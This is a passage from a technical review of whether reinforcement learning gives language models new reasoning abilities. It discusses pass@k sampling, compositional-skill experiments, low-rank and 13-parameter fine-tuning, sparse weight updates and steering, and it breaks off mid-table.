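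The team also ran a larger version of the perplexity test, using solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On olympiad questions that only ProRL solved, training had made R1's solutions more predictable to the model, lowering their perplexity from 1.41 to 1.28. On questions that ProRL could no longer solve, perplexity rose. Longer training seems able to help a model find some new solutions, mostly outside mathematics, but in this case the model lost more solutions than it gained.

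### Supplying the missing successes

If the difficulty is that hard problems never produce a success, a developer can supply one. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds for five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In each round they:

- made 256 attempts at every training problem, several times over, to find out which problems the model solved easily, rarely or never;
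- picked 20 to 43 problems near the boundary between "rarely" and "never", had a teacher model write solutions, and fine-tuned on those;
- ran GRPO on a range of problems that was hard but still produced some successes.

Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. The five base models failed to solve 538 test problems in total, counting a problem once for each model that missed it. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these, but the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so they must also have failed 38 that they had solved before.

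The gain at large $k$ is evidence that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but it isn't clear that reinforcement learning caused the gain. Training on the teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation, which other experiments had already found to expand that range. Cai and colleagues report results for the base model, the ordinary RLVR model and the finished curriculum model, but not for a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so we don't know how much that training alone would have helped.

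Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scores 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. Yet Wen and colleagues considered the same model good enough at mathematics to judge other models' solutions to that exam. Something in the test set-up, such as a tight limit on length, probably kept it from finishing its answers. Training that taught it to finish under those conditions would then count as expanding the set of problems it can solve.

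Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, put the help in the prompt instead. At the start of training, half of the prompts contain two solved examples. This share falls steadily to zero, so the model must eventually succeed without them. They tested the method on Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that appears in little public code. The starting model's pretraining had included Q, but it solved none of the 136 test problems, and only 0.4% when shown examples without further training. After plain GRPO, the model wrote valid Q 89% of the time but solved only 5.0% of the problems. When examples were included and gradually phased out during training, it solved 26.3%.

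The help probably mattered here because a few early successes gave GRPO something to reinforce. The experiment measured only first-attempt success, so we can't infer from it what the starting model could have done in 1,000 attempts. The method is also unreliable. With a different RL algorithm, it raised a word-sorting score from 20% to 67% but cut a matrix-manipulation score from 8.7% to 1.7%.

Both methods get around the exploration limit by using information from outside the model. A developer who has a stronger model or a set of solved examples can do this cheaply.

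### Similar scores without training

If reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of solutions that were already more likely, sampling differently from the base model should have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They sample from the "power distribution", in which the probability of each complete text $x$ is proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is its probability under the base model and $\alpha$ is above 1. With $\alpha = 4$, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

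Lowering the temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens each token separately, without regard to what can follow. Suppose a solution can start with opening A or opening B. Only one full text starts with A, and it has probability 0.44. Two start with B, with probability 0.28 each. With $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution gives A a weight of $0.44^2 \approx 0.19$ and B a weight of $0.28^2 + 0.28^2 \approx 0.16$, so A is more likely. The equivalent low temperature squares the total probability of each opening, which makes B more likely, with a weight of $0.56^2 \approx 0.31$ against $0.44^2 \approx 0.19$ for A. The power distribution therefore favours steps that lead to at least one very likely solution over steps that lead to many less likely ones.

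Nobody can compute these weights for all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate them by repeatedly rewriting parts of the answer. The program extends the answer by one block of tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and has the model rewrite everything after that position. It then compares the old and new versions under $p^\alpha$, corrects for how likely the model was to propose each, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on the result. After several rewrites, it moves on to the next block.

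The sampler's reported first-attempt scores nearly match GRPO's on MATH500 and exceed them on HumanEval, a programming test, and on AlpacaEval, which has no answer key. Unlike GRPO, the sampler kept its advantage over the base model when many attempts were allowed. It uses no reward, training data or verifier.

This evidence has two limitations. The GRPO models had trained on mathematics, so beating them at programming is easier than beating a model trained to program. And two of the three models were from the Qwen2.5 family, whose MATH500 scores also rise after random rewards or an irrelevant prompt. Still, the sampler can only draw on what the base model already contains, so where it matches GRPO's first-attempt score, reaching that score doesn't require a new ability. This doesn't show that GRPO only draws on existing abilities, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

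The sampler needs no training, but it uses much more computation on every question. For example, suppose the model writes an answer in ten blocks, with ten rewrites after each block. Each rewrite replaces half of the existing text on average, so the model writes about 285 blocks to produce ten, more than 28 times the usual amount. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes the resulting delay as impractical for deployment and presents a sampler that works on many candidate texts in parallel, running 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the rewriting with adjustments to the token probabilities as the model writes, and reports a more than tenfold cut in delay.

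*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the waste to choosing at random which positions to rewrite from. Most tokens in a solution are nearly certain, so rewriting from them changes little. The paper's version rewrites mainly from the few positions where several next tokens are plausible.

### What one success in 1,000 attempts is worth

If a base model solves a problem several times in a few hundred attempts, with sound reasoning, the problem was already within its abilities. Failing every attempt is much weaker evidence that the model can't solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that after 256 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence. By the same formula, it could be up to 0.3% after 1,024 failures.

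Pass@k also counts the problems a model solves without distinguishing the methods it uses. If both models solve a problem, they get the same score on it, even if the trained model uses a method that the base model never would. A fall in pass@k doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability, since it may have settled on one approach and now rarely use the others.

A success at large $k$ may be evidence about where an ability came from, but it may be of no use to a user. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. If a program can check the answers, 1,000 attempts will include a correct one 63% of the time, using 1,000 times the compute of a single attempt. Without a check, the user has about 1,000 answers, of which perhaps one is correct. A majority vote won't find it, because any wrong answer that appears more often will win.

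Even a fairly good check may not be enough to identify the correct answer among many samples. If about one sample in a thousand is correct, a check that accepts every correct answer and only 1% of wrong ones still accepts about ten wrong answers for each correct one. More reliable first attempts help a user without a reliable check most on tasks with many steps, where a single error can spoil the result.

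## Experiments on artificial tasks with known prior training

Repeated sampling can't show whether a model's pretraining data included a particular method. So some researchers invent tasks that can't appear in any pretraining data, or pretrain small models on text they generated themselves. They teach a model certain skills, withhold others, and then apply reinforcement learning. Because they know which skills they withheld, they can tell whether reinforcement learning recovered a skill the model had already been taught or produced a new one.

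Because researchers control the prior training, they can also train a model to hide an ability and then try to recover it. A few demonstrations can restore the ability, so a large gain from a tiny dataset doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned anything new.

### Long tasks magnify small gains

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and any mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability $p^n$. The table shows how this probability changes when training raises $p$ from 0.80 to 0.98.

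| Length of task | Success rate at 0.80 per step | Success rate at 0.98 per step | Chance of a success in 256 attempts at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 33% | 90% | ~100% |
| 20 steps | 1.2% | 67% | 95% |
| 60 steps | 1 in 650,000 | 30% | 0.04% |

Given 256 attempts, the untrained model would usually solve the 20-step task, so in a repeated-sampling test, training would appear only to have made the model more reliable. On the 60-step task, the untrained model would need about 450,000 attempts for an even chance of one success, so by any practical test the trained model has a new ability. But training had the same effect in both cases: it made the model better at steps it could already do four times out of five.

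The calculation also suggests that training on the single steps could avoid the sampling limit. In GRPO with groups of eight, only about one group in 80,000 would contain a success on the 60-step task. On the single steps, 83% of groups would contain both successes and failures and so give a training signal.

A model that checks its work can recover from some of its mistakes. If a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.80 learns to find and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective per-step accuracy becomes $0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.9 = 0.98$, even though its first tries are no better. s1 and LIMO seem to teach this habit of checking, which could therefore matter far more on long problems than on short ones.

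### Training on single steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether better single steps are enough. Their program, Algebrarium, generates problems in four unusual algebraic systems. In one, the model adds distances written in base 7 with letters for digits. In another, it adds the positions of three 26-letter wheels. The third uses knitting instructions, in which a stitch and its undoing cancel out, and the fourth uses sequences of Rubik's Cube turns.

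Researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters for 100 GRPO steps, using only problems with one operation. They then tested the models on 800 problems with two to five operations, making 128 attempts at each. Of the problems that a model had failed on every attempt before training, it solved 22.6% at least one time in eight afterwards. The average success rate on these problems was about 60%.

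The team also tested each step separately, multiplied the step accuracies and compared the product with the success rate on the whole problem. The correlations were between 0.69 and 0.96, except in some untrained Llama and Gemma models that solved almost nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create a new ability on long problems purely by strengthening existing skills on short ones.

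Their standard for "new" is fairly easy to meet, though. In their example, training raises per-step accuracy on a five-step problem from 0.3 to 0.7, which lifts the success rate from 0.24% to 17%. At 0.24%, the untrained model would have a 27% chance of solving the problem in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. Some of the problems in the 22.6% may likewise have been solvable with more attempts. Chains of five steps are also too short to test what happens with 60 steps.

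It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learning the required notation. The checker accepted only exact matches, and rewards started near zero even on single operations, then rose sharply within the 100 training steps. The models may have been partly learning the notation, which would help on longer problems too.

Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy on some single operations that they had previously done well, while Qwen models mostly did not. The training objective is the average reward, which can rise even when one skill gets worse, as long as gains on other skills outweigh the loss.

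### Combining skills is a skill of its own

The formula $p^n$ assumes that the model can combine the steps. The function-composition experiments that Qu used as an example show what can happen when it can't. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by removing its vowels or rotating it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16.

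The team first taught these functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model solved examples with the definitions in its prompts, and the team then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to memorise what each function did to answer from the name alone. In the second stage, the model saw only the names and got a reward for a correct final string. The team trained it on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

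| Second-stage training | One function | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | ~90% | under 25% | ~0% | ~0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64% | 27% | ~15% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions to pairs | – | 15% | 2.6% at most | – |

The model trained on single functions solved fewer than 25% of pairs. A model that gets 90% of single functions right should solve about 81% of pairs if errors on single functions are the only obstacle. The team used Gemini-2.5-Pro to classify the failures on three-function problems. The model trained on single functions ignored the composition altogether in more than half of its answers, for instance by analysing only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, these failures disappeared, and most of the remaining mistakes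 were in carrying out individual functions.

The results of repeated sampling also differed from the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found. On five-function problems, a model trained on a mixture of single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the gap shrank as attempts increased. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new abilities because they mostly used problems the base model could already solve.

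This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, but the first stage may have made the starting model unusually bad at combining functions. It had just trained on about 116,000 examples, each involving a single function. That could have taught it to treat any prompt as a single-function question, in which case the later training partly repaired the damage.

In the comparison with supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model learned only from its own correct attempts, so the result is little evidence about distillation from a stronger teacher. He, Li and colleagues (2026) made a stronger comparison in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* by fine-tuning on correct worked solutions generated by a program. The fine-tuned models did well on problems of the size they had trained on but much worse on larger ones,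 where performance dropped less with reinforcement learning.

Skill at combining functions also carried over to another task. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic arithmetic of Countdown as well as the string functions, then applied reinforcement learning to strings only. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems rose from about 17% to 35% when the string training included pairs of functions, but only to about 20% when it used single functions. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely. The best model solved only about 6% of four-number problems.

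### When practice on single skills doesn't transfer

He and colleagues compared practising parts of a task with practising the whole task. Their problems involve data structures, the standard ways of organising information in a program. In a simple problem, the model inserts or deletes an item in a list. In a combined problem, it performs several such operations in a row and gives the final list. They trained one copy of each model on single operations and another on sequences, for the same number of steps.

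Training on sequences improved both kinds of problem, while training on single operations often failed to help with sequences. The gap depended on how the operations fitted together:

- When a sequence repeated one operation, practice on that operation brought a small gain.
- When a sequence mixed insertions and deletions, it brought little or none. This held for Qwen, OLMo and Llama models.
- When the model had to work out several branches and then combine their results, accuracy after single-operation practice soon fell to nearly zero as problems grew, although the model did almost every single operation correctly.

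These results seem to conflict with Algebrarium, where practice on single steps was enough to solve many longer problems. But the steps in an Algebrarium problem all repeat one operation, combining two elements of the same system, and steps like these are the easiest to chain. General-purpose models have probably been trained on so many chains of arithmetic that they need little further training in how to carry a result from one step to the next. That would leave accuracy on each step as the main obstacle, which is the assumption behind the formula.

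The shape of a solution also affects how quickly models learn to combine steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) followed a model as it learned Countdown and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The model also solved problems with more numbers and with tree shapes it hadn't trained on. It mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes stayed difficult.

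Reinforcement learning on combinations sometimes fails too. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on chains of three to five problems in arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. The model improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but not at all if it had included only separate problems.

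Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. A difference in starting success rates may explain the tension. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs of functions, and their model could already solve 5% of three-function problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more, on which an unprepared model may never have earned a reward.

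### How much a model must have seen before

The experiments described so far all started from models already trained on a great deal of ordinary text, which makes it uncertain what the models had learned beforehand. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by pretraining their own models from scratch. The models had only 100 million weights and were trained on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. Each problem's difficulty was set by the number of arithmetic operations, and its setting was a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct, which ruled out lucky guesses.

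In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning then used problems from one of four difficulty ranges. Reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy on problems with 2 to 10 operations but never raised pass@128 on them. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, and the gains were consistent when training used problems with 11 to 14 operations. The pretrained model could already solve some of these, though they were longer than any it had seen. Problems well beyond that range gave too few successes to learn from.

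Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's "edge of competence". They use it to explain conflicting results between studies, arguing that tests on ordinary mathematics and code mostly cover material that models know from pretraining, while experiments on artificial tasks go beyond it. They advise training on problems that the model fails on its first attempt but solves within many attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves.

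Another experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a rare setting. Pretraining included long problems in a common setting, but only two-operation problems in the rare one. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. The model failed to transfer its skills to the rare setting when that setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, it learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the rare setting, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

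So the model needed only simple examples of the rare setting, and reinforcement learning could build longer solutions from them. But 1% isn't small by the standards of low-budget training. If that share is measured in tokens, it is about 100 million, far more than in s1's thousand reasoning traces. The experiment doesn't show whether a short round of fine-tuning just before reinforcement learning could have replaced that exposure.

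Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that more preparation can be a better use of computing than more reinforcement learning. They tested mid-training, an extra stage of next-token training on material close to the problems used later. With the total computing budget fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending a small share of the budget on reinforcement learning gave the best first-attempt scores on problems near the edge of the model's competence, while the hardest problems needed a larger share.

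Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar dependence on methods the model had learned earlier. In one kind of problem, the model had to calculate the result of several operations, and in the other it had to find the starting number from the result. Working forwards through the operations suits the first kind, and undoing them from the end suits the second. They fine-tuned three models on 2,048 solutions each, one on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on an equal mixture, and then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems.

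| Methods in the fine-tuning data | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model previously trained on both methods learned to choose the right one for each problem. Its choices improved within about 40 training steps, and it then became more accurate at carrying out the methods. Neither model previously trained on a single method learned the other one. The model trained only on backward solutions rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems with an unknown starting number but stayed at about 12% on the others.

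### Tasks with a starting success rate near zero

A model might still learn a skill it never shows at first if it were rewarded for partial progress. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with DELTA, a collection of generated programming problems. Some come from Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented new puzzles and a text language for building the factories, so the model couldn't have seen any solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as two greens, a red and two blues.

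Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in this family in 128 attempts at each. The 12,800 failures across 100 puzzles put its average success rate below about 1 in 4,300 at 95% confidence. Ordinary GRPO that rewarded only fully working factories made no progress.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit according to the share of test cases that a factory handled correctly. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of attempts fully correct. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions, which the model could now occasionally produce. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to almost 100%. At 768 attempts per step, the flat stretch took about 350,000 attempts, and anyone watching the scores could reasonably have stopped the run during it.

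This is among the clearest cases of an ability that goes beyond what repeated sampling could find in the starting model. The model learned with the help of a finer-grained score, without solved examples like those that Cai and colleagues and Agashe and colleagues supplied. Even so, the ability may not be entirely new. The factories work much like finite automata, simple machines taught in computer science courses, so the model may have already known the underlying ideas and only had to learn how to express them with unfamiliar parts.

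On a harder family of puzzles, the method raised partial credit a little, but the model never produced a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles can replace partial credit, but only some puzzles work. Practice on recognising colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, while practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers didn't.

In another part of DELTA, the model writes programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on six separate features, such as gravity or a moving box, it solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. This is much better transfer than He and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues suggest that a program can often combine two features by joining two pieces of code, with no new reasoning step. The trained model still almost always failed when a problem needed a different kind of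 solution, such as finding a starting position that makes the motion repeat exactly.

### From small worlds to large models

*OMEGA* (2025), the closest counterpart in ordinary mathematics, agrees with the less optimistic results. Reinforcement learning made models good at separate skills, often with more than 69% accuracy, but in almost all cases the models failed when a problem required two of these skills together. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

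Training directly on combinations looks more promising, and it has worked on far larger models than Zhang and colleagues used. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that solving one requires the answer to the other. On chains of three problems, models with 4 to 30 billion weights scored between 69% and 80% after training on these pairs, compared with 40% to 70% after training on the original problems. The gain was 29 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. This supports practising combinations, but the models could already solve many of the chains, so it doesn't show that they acquired an ability they had completely lacked. In tool calling, where a model has to use outside programs in sequence, He and colleagues also report preliminary signs that practice on single steps transfers poorly.

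The exact thresholds are unlikely to apply to large models. A pretraining share of 1% was enough for a model with 100 million weights trained only on generated word problems. A large model's pretraining data covers most subjects in many forms, so it may need a much smaller share, or the related material may already be enough. The experiment is hard to repeat at full scale because it would require pretraining a large model several times on different data.

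The per-step calculation works for models of any size, but it requires knowing the steps. In Algebrarium, the experimenters defined every step and could check each one automatically. Mathematical proofs and software repairs have no agreed list of steps. Some steps are much harder than others, and the hardest may be deciding what to try. Raising accuracy on routine steps to 98% would barely improve performance on a task that also requires one idea the model almost never produces.

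## How small the weight change can be, and what it does

Researchers who can't control what a model learned in pretraining can still measure how much later training has to change it. They limit how many numbers training may adjust and see when the gains disappear. In the most extreme result so far, a Qwen model gained about ten points across six mathematics benchmarks from training just 13 numbers, which fit in 26 bytes. This suggests, but does not prove, that the model already had the ability, since 26 bytes can't contain much mathematics.

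### Where low ranks are enough

Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. In the supervised runs, high-rank adapters (the pairs of thin matrices that LoRA trains) learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly, which Thinking Machines takes as a sign that the adapters had run out of capacity.

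Besides capacity, adapter placement and batch size can affect how well LoRA works. Adapters on only the attention matrices, which carry information between tokens, did worse than adapters on the model's other large matrices, even though both had about 250 million trained parameters. In some runs, LoRA also lagged at large batch sizes, whatever its rank.

In reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy on GSM8K and MATH problems with a rank-1 adapter as with full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. On a harder collection of problems, Qwen3-8B-Base learned at almost the same pace at every rank, and with LoRA it also began to backtrack and check its work. Hugging Face repeated the comparison on a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B. According to its TRL documentation, the rank-1 run earned the same average training reward as full fine-tuning over 500 steps and used much less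 memory.

### One bit per attempt

Thinking Machines had expected this result after estimating how much information each kind of training provides. At typical loss values, a token of example text carries about one bit that the model would have to memorise, so a thousand traces of 5,000 tokens each would hold about 5 million bits. In reinforcement learning, each attempt gets one verdict, which carries at most one bit, so a thousand attempts of the same length provide at most a thousand bits.

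The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each:

$$10{,}000 \times 32 \times 1\ \text{bit} = 320{,}000\ \text{bits}.$$

A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trained parameters. Experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a network can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, almost 20 times what it needs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts in training, so Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce it too.

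The figure of one bit per attempt comes from the form of the update. In a basic policy-gradient algorithm, each attempt contributes $G = S \cdot A$, where $S$ is the direction in weight space that makes the attempt more likely and $A$ is its advantage. $S$ depends only on the model and the text it wrote. The reward rule $R$ affects the update only through $A$, so

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A).$$

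The left side is the information that the update carries about the reward rule, given the training so far, and $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage. With a yes-or-no reward, each attempt adds at most one bit, and it adds a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, the reward carries about 0.14 bits per attempt. If the model never succeeds, the reward carries no information. Thinking Machines notes that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could learn more from each attempt.

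The true amount can be far below this ceiling. In the single-problem experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made about two million attempts, but the answer key was one number, 12.8, which about a dozen bits can specify.

A more serious problem is that the count measures what training reveals about the reward rule, not what the model learns to do. In Go, a short program can encode the rules and determine who won, so a learner can get only a small, fixed amount of information about the reward, even from millions of games. Yet a program that starts from random weights needs a large network to play well, because training works out the consequences of the rules and the network has to store them. A low bit count therefore doesn't guarantee that a small adapter will be enough. The success of rank 1 in mathematics is an experimental finding, and it probably depends more on the pretrained model than on the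 reward.

If the count did determine the necessary capacity, richer rewards should require higher ranks. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density*, Gernitis's 2026 course project at Stanford, tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with three kinds of reward. The first was one verdict on the final answer. The second was a score for each reasoning step, from a grading model that didn't see the correct answer. The third was a score for each token, based on the probability a larger Qwen model assigned to it. He tested each reward at five ranks and with full fine-tuning, and ran each combination three times, for 54 runs in total.

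Rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning with all three rewards: 55.0% against 55.3% with answer verdicts, 46.7% against 48.3% with step scores, and 42.7% against 42.0% with token scores. The step-score figures are peaks, because those runs later fell to almost zero. The model had learned to write more and more steps until it reached the length limit without giving an answer.

Gernitis concludes that the prediction is false, but this student project is too small to show that. He tested on only 100 problems, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 5 points before averaging. Each run also made only 1,600 attempts, totaling at most 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter for this model has roughly a million parameters and can store about 2 million bits, so even learning one bit from every token would barely have filled it.

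### TinyLoRA: 13 trained numbers

Ordinary LoRA can't go much below 3 million trained parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model, because even at rank 1 the size of each adapter depends on the dimensions of the matrix it modifies. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence with a method called TinyLoRA.

They start from the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. They keep only the strongest few, usually two. LoRA-XS, an earlier method, places a small trainable matrix $R$ between these directions:

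$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^\top.$$

$U$ holds the output directions, $\Sigma$ the strengths and $V$ the input directions, and all three stay frozen. With two patterns, $R$ is a 2 × 2 matrix, so it has four numbers no matter how large $W$ is.

TinyLoRA then replaces $R$ with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices $P_i$:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i.$$

Training adjusts only the values $v_i$. With $u = 1$, each weight matrix has a single trained number, which sets the size of one predetermined change.

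Finally, several matrices can share one trainable number. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices each, which makes 196 trainable numbers without sharing. Sharing each one among up to 16 matrices leaves 13, which appears to be where the paper's figure comes from. Adjusting these 13 numbers changes billions of the model's weights at once.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 8,523 hard competition problems, making eight attempts at each on three passes through the set. The scores are percentages:

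| Benchmark | Untrained | 13 numbers trained | 196 numbers | 100,352 numbers | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| Minerva | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
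| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters raised the score by 9.8 points and training 196 raised it by 12.9, compared with 14.9 for full training. However, Morris and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and fully trained models from another team's paper, so differences in testing may account for part of the gain.

The GSM8K baseline is also uncertain. The table gives 88.2% for the untrained model, but the text and a separate GSM8K experiment use 76%. In that experiment, 13 numbers brought the score to 91%, a gain of 15 points from the lower baseline but only about 3 from the higher one. (The table also gives 76.0% as the starting score of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.)

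The uneven gains across benchmarks suggest some recall of pretraining data. On MATH500, AIME 2024 and AMC, which had leaked into the pretraining of related Qwen models, training 13 numbers produced about three quarters of the gain from full training. On Minerva, which showed almost no sign of leakage, it produced only 1.4 of the 12.9 points gained from full training. But training 196 numbers produced most of the Minerva gain as well, so recall can't be the whole explanation.

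Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with so few trainable parameters. On GSM8K, it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from examples has to fit everything in them, including wording that doesn't affect the answer, whereas a reward singles out what matters. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because the model learned from its own text in reinforcement learning and from supplied solutions in supervised fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues note that supervised training on a model's own outputs might behave differently.

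Overall, Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same score. A Llama model reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 trained numbers but barely improved with fewer than five. In the smaller 3-billion-weight versions, training 100 numbers brought Qwen to about 74% and Llama to about 60%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer numbers to get within 5% of their best performance. Both comparisons suggest that the necessary change is smaller when pretraining has given the model more to build on.

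### Which weights move when all of them can

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, but reinforcement learning seems to leave most of them almost unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after this training, including some that learned from human preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. In R1-Zero, 86% did, although the other 14% is about 94 billion weights. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6 to 15% stayed the same.

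Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to the originals and scored at least as well. This doesn't make training cheaper by itself, because they first needed a full run to find out which weights to train.

The changes had nearly full rank, which is possible even when few weights change. A 4096 × 4096 matrix with non-zero entries only along its diagonal has full rank, although just 0.02% of its entries are non-zero. This is also compatible with the success of rank-1 adapters. Full fine-tuning doesn't minimize the rank of its changes, so it can spread them over thousands of directions even when one would have given the same score.

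Some of the apparent stability comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which a weight near 0.02 can move only in steps of about 0.00012, so smaller changes disappear. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that few weights stay unchanged when measured at higher precision. It argues that rounding can't be the full explanation, though, because the visible changes fall in much the same places from run to run, even with different data and training recipes.

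In contrast, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that models trained by reinforcement learning, unlike supervised models, don't share their main directions of change. The two findings are compatible if separate runs adjust many of the same weights but in different combinations. We can't tell whether an ability is new from the unchanged weights or their location.

The weight changes may be sparse because of the training text more than the reward. Mukherjee and colleagues also found sparse changes after supervised training on a model's own successful answers, and they suggest that a model needs little adjustment to fit text it would probably have written anyway. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the gains to large changes in the probabilities of a minority of output tokens, mostly ones that were unlikely before. A few such tokens can change how the rest of a solution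 proceeds.

### Steering an untrained model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the effect of training without changing the base model's weights. They recorded a trained model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as it worked through problems. Then they averaged the activations over each sentence and used a small neural network to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.

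For each category they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, pushes it towards that kind of step. The base model then wrote the answers while the trained model ran alongside. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activations determined which vector to add. These are some of the scores on MATH500:

| Trained model | Training method | Base model | Base model with steering | Trained model's score | Share of gap recovered |
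|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
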